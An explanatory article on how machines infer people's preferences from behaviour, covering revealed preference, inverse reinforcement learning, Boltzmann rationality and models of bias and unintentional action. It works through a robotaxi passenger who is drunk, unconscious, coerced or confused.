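# Inferring what people want when they are intoxicated, incapacitated, coerced or confused

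## How machines infer wants from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use records of purchases. Engineers use driving logs, spoken orders and ratings of chatbot answers, because nobody can write down in advance everything a machine should aim for. Nearly all the methods assume that people pursue their goals in a roughly sensible way, with some random error. This assumption is often good enough, but it becomes doubtful when the person is drunk, unconscious, under threat or confused, which is also when a wrong guess can do a lot of harm.

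A passenger gets into a self-driving car and tells it to go home. A few minutes later the car receives a different instruction. The passenger may be drunk and now asking for a bar, or may have passed out with an elbow on the stop button. Someone in the next seat may be threatening the passenger, who asks for the bar out of fear. Or the passenger may have dementia and be asking for a house the family sold years ago.

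Parts of this already happen in robotaxis. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on the way home from a birthday party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. In Austin, Waymo's robotaxi service led to 99 emergency calls in its first nine months about passengers who did not respond at the end of a ride, according to PCWPlus' *Elalszanak az utasok a robotaxikban, sorra riasztják miattuk a mentőket*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Waymo's remote staff often could not tell whether a passenger was asleep, drunk or seriously ill.

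### Preferences, choices and rewards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Here, the word means what a person wants all things considered, which can differ from what they do at a given moment.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and to drop all talk of mental states. Under this approach, called revealed preference, a shopper who picks bundle x when bundle y was also affordable reveals a preference for x over y, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019). Samuelson added a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal one for y over x on another occasion. A passenger who picks home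 at eleven and the bar at twenty past, with both on offer throughout, fails the test. An analyst can restore consistency by treating "home at eleven" and "home at twenty past" as different goods, but then the first order gives no information about the second.

The most radical form of revealed preference theory holds that preferences are only patterns in choice. On this view, a drunk passenger's order could not misstate what the passenger wants, because there is no preference apart from the choices. Most economists have not followed Samuelson that far. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives one standard reason. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "I chose it because I preferred it" means only "I chose it because I chose it". The idea of impaired choice depends on the ordinary notion of a preference as a state of mind that helps to cause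 behaviour but sometimes fails to.

Machine learning researchers adopted the practice of inferring preferences from choices, and they express those preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Mathematicians have proved that any preference ranking that obeys certain axioms can be expressed this way, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains. In chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A program can then use the rule to learn good play by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. But there is no obvious rule for scoring how well someone scrambles an egg or how good a ride home is.

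Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, favouring those under which the observed behaviour outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin.

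The method works at scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the largest published application that they know of. But better recommendations don't establish that the inferred rewards are the travellers' real motives. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward function is acceptable if the aim is only to imitate good behaviour and it helps the imitation, but not if the aim is to learn what people want.

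### Orders and ratings as choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) began with demonstrations, such as a program inferring what a person wants from how they drive. Passengers, however, mostly talk, press buttons and leave ratings. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one scheme covers nearly all of this behaviour. The scheme treats each piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options and uses a "grounding" to translate every option into something the machine could do.

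For a demonstration, the options are all the routes the person could have driven. For a comparison, they are the two routes on the screen. For a spoken order, they are the things the person might have said, and the grounding maps each sentence to the trips that would satisfy it. Switching a machine off also counts as a choice, between pressing the button and leaving it alone. A press means that the person prefers what the machine has done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues want a robot to learn from a press that its plan was bad, and to avoid the same plan in future.

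Ratings are slightly harder to describe as choices. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as the choice of a point on a scale, while *MAVRL* (2026) gives ratings a separate equation, in which better behaviour makes a higher category more probable. Comparisons are the most commercially important type of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, annotators pick the better of two answers. A program infers a reward function from their picks, which is then used to train the chatbot.

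### The Boltzmann model

All of these methods need a rule that connects wants to choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann model of noisily rational choice, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. If a person with reward function $r$ faces a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

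where $r(c)$ is the reward of what option $c$ leads to. The rationality parameter $\beta$ (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best option takes all the probability. In between, people make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Throughout, a higher beta means more reliable choice; some papers use the inverse, $1/\beta$, so their numbers run the other way.

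Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential in the Boltzmann formula by supposing we know only that a person gets, on average, within some distance of the best available reward. The formula is then the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger distance means a lower beta.

Economists derived the same formula in a different way. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer can't see everything they care about. If the unseen parts follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choices the observer sees follow the Boltzmann probabilities exactly.

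The formula has two readings, which share the same arithmetic but imply different actions when a passenger unexpectedly asks a car to go to a bar. Under the noise reading, the request may be an error, and the car would serve the passenger best by driving home. Under the economists' reading, the passenger has a reason the car doesn't know about, such as a friend's birthday, and the car should go to the bar.

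Researchers pay little attention to beta. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. The model is still in everyday use, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), and chatbot training still typically applies one beta to every annotator and every comparison.

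In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) varied beta, which sets how rational a person's judgements are assumed to be. They used a language model to estimate how likely each judgement was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered beta where the estimate was high. The chatbot trained this way chose biased answers less often, even though biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one in the training data. The labels came from test questions built to provoke bias, and the errors were simulated, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of beta matters than guidance on how to set it for real people.

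### Three requests for a bar

In a simple model of the drunk passenger's ride, the car considers only two hypotheses: the passenger wants to go home, or the passenger wants to go to the bar. The place the passenger wants is worth 2 and the other is worth 0. Based on the first order and the passenger's past trips, the car initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to home. The passenger then asks for the bar three times.

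Bayes' rule multiplies the current probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the request under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a passenger who wants the bar asks for it with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88, and a passenger who wants to go home asks for the bar by mistake with probability 0.12. Each request therefore multiplies the odds on the bar by $e^2$, about 7.4, and three requests multiply them by $e^6$, about 403. The odds on home start at 9 to 1 and end at 9 to 403, a probability of about 0.02.

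With $\beta = 0.1$ the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Each request shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.22, and three requests together shift them by 1.82. The probability of home is still about 0.83.

| Beta | Chance that a request names the place the passenger wants | Probability of "wants home" after one request | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
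| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The passenger says the same words in every row, and only their assumed reliability changes. That changes the conclusion from the passenger almost certainly wanting to go to the bar to very probably wanting to go home.

The table also depends on two other assumptions. $\beta$ and the value gap enter the calculation only as a product, so a car that took the passenger to be sober but almost indifferent ($\beta = 1$, gap 0.2) would also end at 0.83. The calculation also treats the three requests as separate pieces of evidence, but drunk people repeat themselves. If one passing fixation produced all three requests, they should count as roughly one, and with $\beta = 1$ home would still have a probability of 0.55.

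Ghosal and colleagues argue that a designer who is unsure of beta should guess low. They prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of that person's true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. When a person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains one of the best-fitting answers at any beta. In their simulations, mostly of navigation on a grid, overestimating beta did much more damage than underestimating it.

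For a car with a passenger, the advice has a drawback that those simulations did not measure. At $\beta = 0.1$, a sober passenger who has changed their mind must ask to go to the bar eleven times before the probability of "wants home" drops below one half, and most people would think the car was broken well before then.

### Four conditions, four different faults

Skalse and Abate observe that every standard IRL model is misspecified for human beings, meaning that it does not match how people really choose, and they doubt that anyone will ever build one that does outside narrow settings. But the four passengers depart from the Boltzmann model in different ways, and changing beta directly addresses only one of them.

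With the drunk passenger, the fault lies in the reliability of choice. The passenger is really choosing, from the options that the car assumes and with a fair idea of what a bar is. The car's estimate goes wrong because it expects a steadier chooser than the one in the seat. (If alcohol pushes people consistently towards one kind of option, a single number for random error will not capture that either.)

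The unconscious passenger has made no choice, but the scheme of Jeon and colleagues would treat the elbow on the stop button as a choice of stopping over riding on. With a gap of 2 and $\beta = 1$, one press would multiply the odds that the passenger wants to stop by the same factor of 7.4. The correct factor is 1, because a limp body is equally likely to land on the button whatever the passenger wanted. The error occurs at the first step, when the car counts a movement as an action.

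Fear, by contrast, can make a person choose very reliably. The threatened passenger is choosing between going to the bar unharmed and going home with an injury, but the car assumes the options are simply the bar and home. Suppose that the passenger wants to go home, and that the injury would lower the value of going home by 10 on the same scale. With $\beta = 1$, the passenger then asks for the bar with a probability of 0.9997, while the car's model predicts 0.12. A passenger who wanted the bar anyway would ask for it just as surely, so the requests carry almost no information about the destination, and the probability of "wants home" should stay at 0.9 however many times the passenger asks. The car's error is in the set of options it assumes. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a machine that has to guess what a person was choosing between may guess wrong, which then makes its inference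 about rewards less accurate.

The passenger with dementia may choose consistently from an honest set of options and still mislead the car, because the choice rests on a false belief. In Beck's example, Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who ignores the belief will conclude that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoon. Both IRL and its counterpart in economics commonly rule out such cases by assuming what Rawat and Rust call rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the actual probabilities. Under that assumption, a request for the old address shows a wish to visit a house full of strangers, which contradicts the earlier order to go home. For the passenger, the two orders may well express the same wish. Lowering beta would make the car give less weight to the address, and therefore to the evidence that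 the passenger wants to be at home.

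## Behaviour that is not intentional

When a sleeping passenger's arm slides off the armrest and lands on the door control, the car needs a way to determine whether the movement was an action. The usual starting point is the philosophical account of intentional action.

### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats an action as intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone who pressed a button might answer "to get some air", but the question doesn't apply if they answer "I didn't realise I was pressing anything". Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), held that a reason consists of a want and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the two must cause the action.

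Both philosophers thought that an act is intentional only under some description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch and, with that one movement, intentionally turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Similarly, a passenger who reaches for the window button and hits the stop button has intentionally pressed a button but unintentionally stopped the car, and the car's log records only the stop.

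Reflexes, seizures and tremor are not intentional under any description. Sleepwalking looks more purposeful, since sleepwalkers can open doors and avoid furniture, but they usually can't give a reason for what they are doing, either at the time or afterwards.

A movement can match something a person wants without being intentional. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and who knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want caused the movement and the movement satisfied the want, yet he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, even with conclusive evidence that its passenger wanted to get out, a car could be wrong to treat a touch on the door control as an order.

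### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason sorted errors by where they arise. In a slip or a lapse, the person has a suitable plan and fails to carry it out. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan was wrong. Reason's *Human Error* (1990) puts failures of attention under slips and failures of memory under lapses, and divides mistakes into two kinds. A passenger could make any of these errors:

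- Slip: the passenger wants the window open and presses the stop button.
- Lapse: the passenger means to add a stop at the pharmacy and forgets.
- Rule-based mistake: the passenger asks for the ring road because it is usually faster at night, and tonight it is closed.
- Knowledge-based mistake: in a strange city, the passenger works out from a map which station the train leaves from, and gets it wrong.

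Mistakes are intentional actions, and they reveal a good deal about a person's goal to an observer who knows what the person believed. Lapses mislead by omission. If a passenger forgets to ask for a stop at the pharmacy, a car that also learns from what people leave out will infer that the stop didn't matter.

A capture error, in Norman's terms, is a slip in which a familiar routine takes over. A woman who changed jobs a month ago sets off for a meeting across town, gets lost in thought and turns towards her old office. She indicates, checks the mirror and steers with complete control, but she never intends to go there. The turn is good evidence of what she wanted last year. Habits complicate preference inference because they are regular, and the Boltzmann model treats regular behaviour as a sign of a strong preference. But a car that infers where its driver wants to go can't simply ignore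 habits, since most of them still take people where they want to go.

Whether compulsive scrolling is intentional is more open to dispute. The person can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" about each flick of the thumb ("to see the next post"), but may have no answer about the two hours they spent scrolling. Most plausibly, they scroll intentionally but spend the evening on it unintentionally. A program that learns from the flicks would correctly infer that they wanted to see the next post, but would be wrong to conclude that they wanted to spend the evening scrolling.

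Weak-willed acts, by contrast, are intentional. Consider a passenger who has resolved to stop drinking but asks a self-driving car to go to a bar, knowing that going home would be better all things considered, and regrets it in the morning. The request is intentional because the passenger had a reason for it and could have stated that reason, yet it does not reflect the passenger's preference. Even a car that could perfectly distinguish intentional acts from unintentional ones would not catch this error by screening out the unintentional ones.

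### A goal for every act

In *It's as if you went into a bathroom in a bar*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) jokes about analysts who don't ask whether behaviour is intentional. He imagines seeing a man urinating on his own shoes and deciding that the man must like having wet shoes, when the obvious explanation is that he has bad aim.

Gelman criticises a textbook account of why people avoid small gambles. On this account, someone who is indifferent between a certain $40 and a coin flip for $100 must value the first $40 as much as the next $60. Gelman objects that a value curve that bends this sharply within $100 gives implausible results for larger sums. If the value of an extra dollar kept falling at that rate, it would be less than a thousandth of its starting value after $1,000, and nobody would bother to negotiate a salary.

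McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs under which its behaviour is optimal, though the interpretation may be trivial. For instance, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that the system can't affect. A goal that fits the movement of the sleeping passenger's arm is therefore evidence that the passenger meant something by it only if the goal explains the movement better than gravity does.

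### The mixture likelihood

A mixture likelihood builds that comparison into the inference. It supposes that a movement $a$ comes from goal-directed choice with probability $p$, and otherwise from a process that has nothing to do with the goal:

$$P(a \mid r) = p\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, r(a'))} + (1-p)\,q(a)$$

The fraction is the Boltzmann model, with reward function $r$ and rationality parameter $\beta$. The term $q(a)$ is the probability that the other process, such as a falling arm, produces the movement. It does not depend on $r$, so it is the same for every goal the person might have.

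Suppose the car gives a probability of 0.1 to "wants to get out" and 0.9 to "wants to ride on", and that a slumped body presses the door control half the time ($q = 0.5$). If $\beta = 1$ and the value gap between the two outcomes is 2, the plain Boltzmann model multiplies the odds on getting out by 7.4 after one press. The mixture gives smaller factors. It also sets a ceiling, which the factor approaches as the gap grows so large that a person who wants to get out always presses and a person who wants to ride on never does:

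$$\frac{p + (1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q} = 1 + \frac{p}{(1-p)\,q}$$

| Probability that the press is goal-directed ($p$) | Factor when the gap is 2 | Ceiling on the factor | Highest possible probability of "wants to get out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | none | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 19 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Lowering $\beta$ provides no such ceiling. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 100, one press multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Designers assume very large gaps for doors and emergency stops, so a car that only lowers $\beta$ could still treat a press from a limp arm as near-certain proof of what the passenger wants.

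The ceiling also depends on how likely the unintentional process is to produce the movement. If the door opened only after two different presses in the right order, and a slumped body produced that sequence one time in a hundred, then at $p = 0.5$ the ceiling would be 101 and a single attempt could raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.92. A coherent spoken sentence is even stronger evidence, because unconscious people hardly ever produce one.

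Repeated presses, like the drunk passenger's repeated requests, may share a single cause. If one resting arm causes three presses at $p = 0.5$, the ceiling for all three together is still 3, whereas treating them as independent would raise it to 27. So $p$ should describe the passenger's state rather than each press.

The formula fits an involuntary movement, such as an arm falling, better than it fits a slip. When someone hits the stop button while reaching for the window button, the error depends on their goal, so the position of the wrong button is evidence of which button they wanted. A mixture that treats the press as pure noise discards this evidence.

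### Robots that learn from a push

Robotics researchers met the same problem when people began to push robot arms. Standard controllers let the arm give way and then return to its original path, which amounts to setting $p$ to zero. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argued that people often push a robot because it is doing the task wrongly, so the robot should learn from the push. In a study with ten participants, a robot that learned from pushes required less force and less time from people than one that returned to its original path.

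The robot in these experiments carried a cup and scored each possible path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's angle and its height above the table. After a push, it estimated the path the person had in mind and adjusted the weights:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the robot's list of weights, $\Phi(\xi_h)$ holds the features of the person's path, $\Phi(\xi_r)$ holds those of the robot's path, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A person who pushes the arm down towards the table often tilts the cup as well, and the robot then wrongly learns that people like tilted cups. In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most and treating the other changes as accidental. The 2021 paper develops this method.

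In a simulation with a clumsy user, the one-feature rule cut the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup's angle and height both needed correcting, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle but did worse on the height. It produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but did not significantly reduce the time or force people used. Under this rule, if the accidental tilt is larger than the intended lowering, the robot learns from the tilt and ignores the lowering.

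*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) goes further and lets the robot disregard a whole push. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A push that is harder than necessary suggests that the person wanted something the robot has no feature for. The robot uses this comparison to estimate the probability that some known goal explains the push. It then uses a version of the mixture likelihood to scale its update, from the full step down to nothing.

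Twelve people also tested this method. When they corrected something outside the robot's set of features, its path ended up significantly closer to the one they wanted than under the ordinary rule. When they corrected a feature it knew, the two methods did equally well. But in a separate test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that a cup of coffee stayed away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

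These participants all pushed on purpose. A low score means that no goal on the robot's list explains the push, which could come from a limp arm or from a deliberate correction that the designers did not foresee. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could either ignore such input or stop and ask. Ignoring it is right when the arm is limp, but overrules a person who meant to correct the robot.

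More recent work also uses the timing of a correction. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections by 120 people. They treat a correction as better than what it replaced, but not necessarily ideal. They also assume the person saw the robot's behaviour getting worse just before stepping in. Combining these two assumptions worked well for inferring goals and forecasting corrections, even with people whose data the model had not seen. Timing might also help with the sleeping passenger, because a deliberate press tends to follow something the car did, while an arm can slip at any moment. The car would need data on accidental touches to use this difference.

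### The inversion problem

Recommendation systems learn from far more behaviour than robot arms do, and much of it is automatic. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has settled on keeping a few small bags in the house. As the bags disappear, the pantry orders larger ones, then more of them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and has mixed feelings about the pantry.

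Kleinberg and colleagues call working back from behaviour to a state of mind an inversion problem, and compare it to sonar. A submarine crew can turn echo times into distances only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring a state of mind from clicks requires knowing the psychology that produces them, which collecting more clicks does not provide. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Human bias in algorithm design*.

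Kleinberg and colleagues' best evidence is an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that orders friends' posts ranked those by friends of another race lower in the United States, and those by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, the same users said they valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results fit the idea that the algorithm had learned from clicks people made automatically. The survey answers are the weakest evidence, because people may tell researchers what makes them look good.

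One partial remedy is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. If people click on a kind of post but rarely read to the end or comment, their clicks are weaker evidence of what they want. Another remedy is to survey a small sample of users about what they want on reflection and apply the pattern to other users. Search engines have long used a simpler correction. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, and engineers who measured this effect with eye-tracking could adjust for it. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no formal method for the general problem.

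Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. This definition is contestable because deliberation is not always the better guide, and they note that practised automatic responses can work better than careful ones. Their pantry example is subtler than the definition, because the owner does want some Doritos, and a pantry that banned them to match the owner's more deliberate choices would also get the owner's preferences wrong.

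### Reading motives into activity

Some newer systems try to infer the state of mind directly. *MindZero* (2026) describes a method that estimates a user's current goals and beliefs from everything the user has done so far, to offer help unasked. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond explicitly to the inversion problem. Their software records at least four days of a person's computer use, and a language model then looks for actions that recur or conflict and proposes motives for them.

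Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. The inferred motives scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for statements from an earlier system that mostly recorded facts. They scored somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72), but the difference was not statistically significant. Such ratings are a weak test, because people readily accept general descriptions of character as true of them in particular. In a second study, with 12 people, suggestions based on the inferred motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84 out of 7) and no lower for immediate usefulness.

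The errors resemble those in Gelman's bathroom example. The system wrongly interpreted one participant's unconscious habits, such as drifting to social media or booking appointments, as a response to pressure at work. It also inferred that cooking with friends was in harmful conflict with another participant's research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was a problem. Zhao and colleagues say that the system tends to overinterpret, and suggest giving the model an option not to name a motive. They say that doing this reliably is an open technical problem.

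## Modelling biased and mistaken choosers

Even a car that ignored every accidental touch would receive orders that its passengers mean but later regret. Suppose that every morning for a month, a passenger tells the car to drive to a vegetarian cafe, then sees a bakery on the way and asks to stop there instead. A program that counted only where the car stopped would infer that the passenger prefers the bakery. A friend who had heard the orders would more likely say that the passenger wants to go to the cafe but keeps giving in to temptation.

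Bias-aware inference tries to reach the friend's conclusion by calculation. It needs a planner, meaning a rule that turns a person's wants, beliefs and biases into a probability for each possible action. The designer gives every combination of wants, beliefs and biases a starting probability. Bayes' rule then favours the combinations under which the person's actual behaviour was likely:

$$P(r, b, k \mid a_{1:T}) \propto P(a_{1:T} \mid r, b, k)\, P(r, b, k)$$

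Here $r$ is the reward function, which represents what the person wants, $b$ is the person's beliefs, $k$ is the strength of the bias, and $a_{1:T}$ is the actions so far. Summing over all beliefs and biases gives a probability for each reward function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the special case where the designer assumes that the beliefs are true and the bias is zero.

### Temptation and hyperbolic discounting

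Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. If the value falls by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, which economists call exponential discounting, the passing of time never reverses a person's ranking of two rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay $d$ keeps the fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its value, where $k$ measures impatience. This fraction drops steeply at first and then levels off. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so $100 today wins. Seen from a month away, $100 on day 30 is worth $3.23 and $110 on day 31 is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait. When day 30 comes, they take the $100.

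The passenger's mornings fit this pattern. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 and is six steps from home, the bakery is worth 6 and is four steps from home, and $k = 1$. When the passenger leaves home, the discounted value of the cafe is 10/7, or 1.43, and that of the bakery is 6/5, or 1.2. At the bakery door, the bakery is worth its full 6, while the cafe, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3, or 3.3.

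The car can compare this explanation with others. In the table below, four hypotheses start out equally probable, "prefers the bakery" means that the same two values are swapped, and choices follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$.

| Hypothesis | Chance of asking for the cafe at home | Chance of asking for the bakery at its door | Chance of both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
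| Prefers the cafe, no discounting | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prefers the bakery, no discounting | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prefers the cafe, hyperbolic | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Prefers the bakery, hyperbolic | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Without discounting, one of the two orders must be a rare error, and the two cancel out as evidence. Hyperbolic discounting makes both orders unsurprising, especially for a passenger who prefers the cafe. After one morning, the total probability that the passenger prefers the cafe rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If each morning counts as separate evidence, it reaches 0.96 after four, even though the car has never gone to the cafe.

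In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a fuller version of this model for imaginary people walking around a small grid town. They distinguished naive discounters, who don't foresee their own change of mind, from sophisticated ones, who do. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she ends up eating donuts. A steady preference for donuts would not explain her path, because another branch of the shop is slightly nearer to where she starts. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

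In another example, the same person makes three trips, going to the donut shop twice and taking Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, because the detour makes little sense for someone who would rather have donuts. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The probability depends on how much random noise the designer thinks likely beforehand, and it rose when Evans and colleagues assumed high noise was less likely.

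There are more possible explanations if the walker may be wrong about which places are open. Beth's road also leads past a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and settled for the cafe.

The walker is imaginary and has no true preferences to check the model against, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe, then rated several explanations of a new trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without being told what the walker liked or knew. The model and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

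In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. The reported margin was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The judges clearly recognised temptation when they already knew the walker's tastes, but there is much less evidence that they would infer a preference for the option chosen less often. Agreement with human intuition also doesn't show that the intuition is right, and Evans and colleagues made finding a different standard one of their priorities for further work.

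When a person's plans conflict over time, it is also unclear which one to count as the preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example in which, before discounting, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home.

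Skalse and Abate prove that if people discount in any way other than exponentially, even unlimited observation of their behaviour is generally not enough to identify the best course of action. Evans and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by treating the undiscounted values as the real preferences. That choice is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the data, and a passenger could object that what they want at the bakery door counts too.

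### Biases as changes to one equation

Temptation is one bias among dozens. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, brought many of them into a single framework by altering the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, such as at a road junction. For each possible action $a$, the formula adds the immediate reward $r$ to the value of the next situation $s'$, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$. It then averages this sum over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities $P$. $V(s)$ is the highest of these averages. A perfectly rational planner solves the equation exactly, and each bias changes one part of it.

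| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Pick better actions more often, but not always | Random error (the Boltzmann model) |
| Probabilities $P$ | Treat likely results as nearly certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities $P$ | Shift weight towards good or bad results | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward $r$ | Shrink large amounts and give losses a different weight from gains | Loss aversion |
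| Adding present and future | Count mainly the most intense moment | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Discount steeply, or stop after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations each had a reward at one of four levels, which gives 64 possible reward functions. A program used up to 30 observed actions to calculate the exact probability of each reward function, so approximation errors could not cause a poor result.

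When the program wrongly assumed a Boltzmann chooser, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. In one example, a short-sighted person is on a grid with one reward nearby and another further off. The person walks to the near one because they haven't looked far enough to see the other. A program that assumes they have seen both infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

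How badly the inference goes wrong depends on the type of bias and on how heavily the program relies on the behaviour. Chan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10 in the wrong model. At $\beta = 0$ the program would have kept its starting probabilities, so it could not have done worse than no inference. Their result therefore gives some support to Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess $\beta$ low. A roughly correct model of the bias also helped. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength, or even the wrong form of short-sightedness, worked better than using the Boltzmann model.

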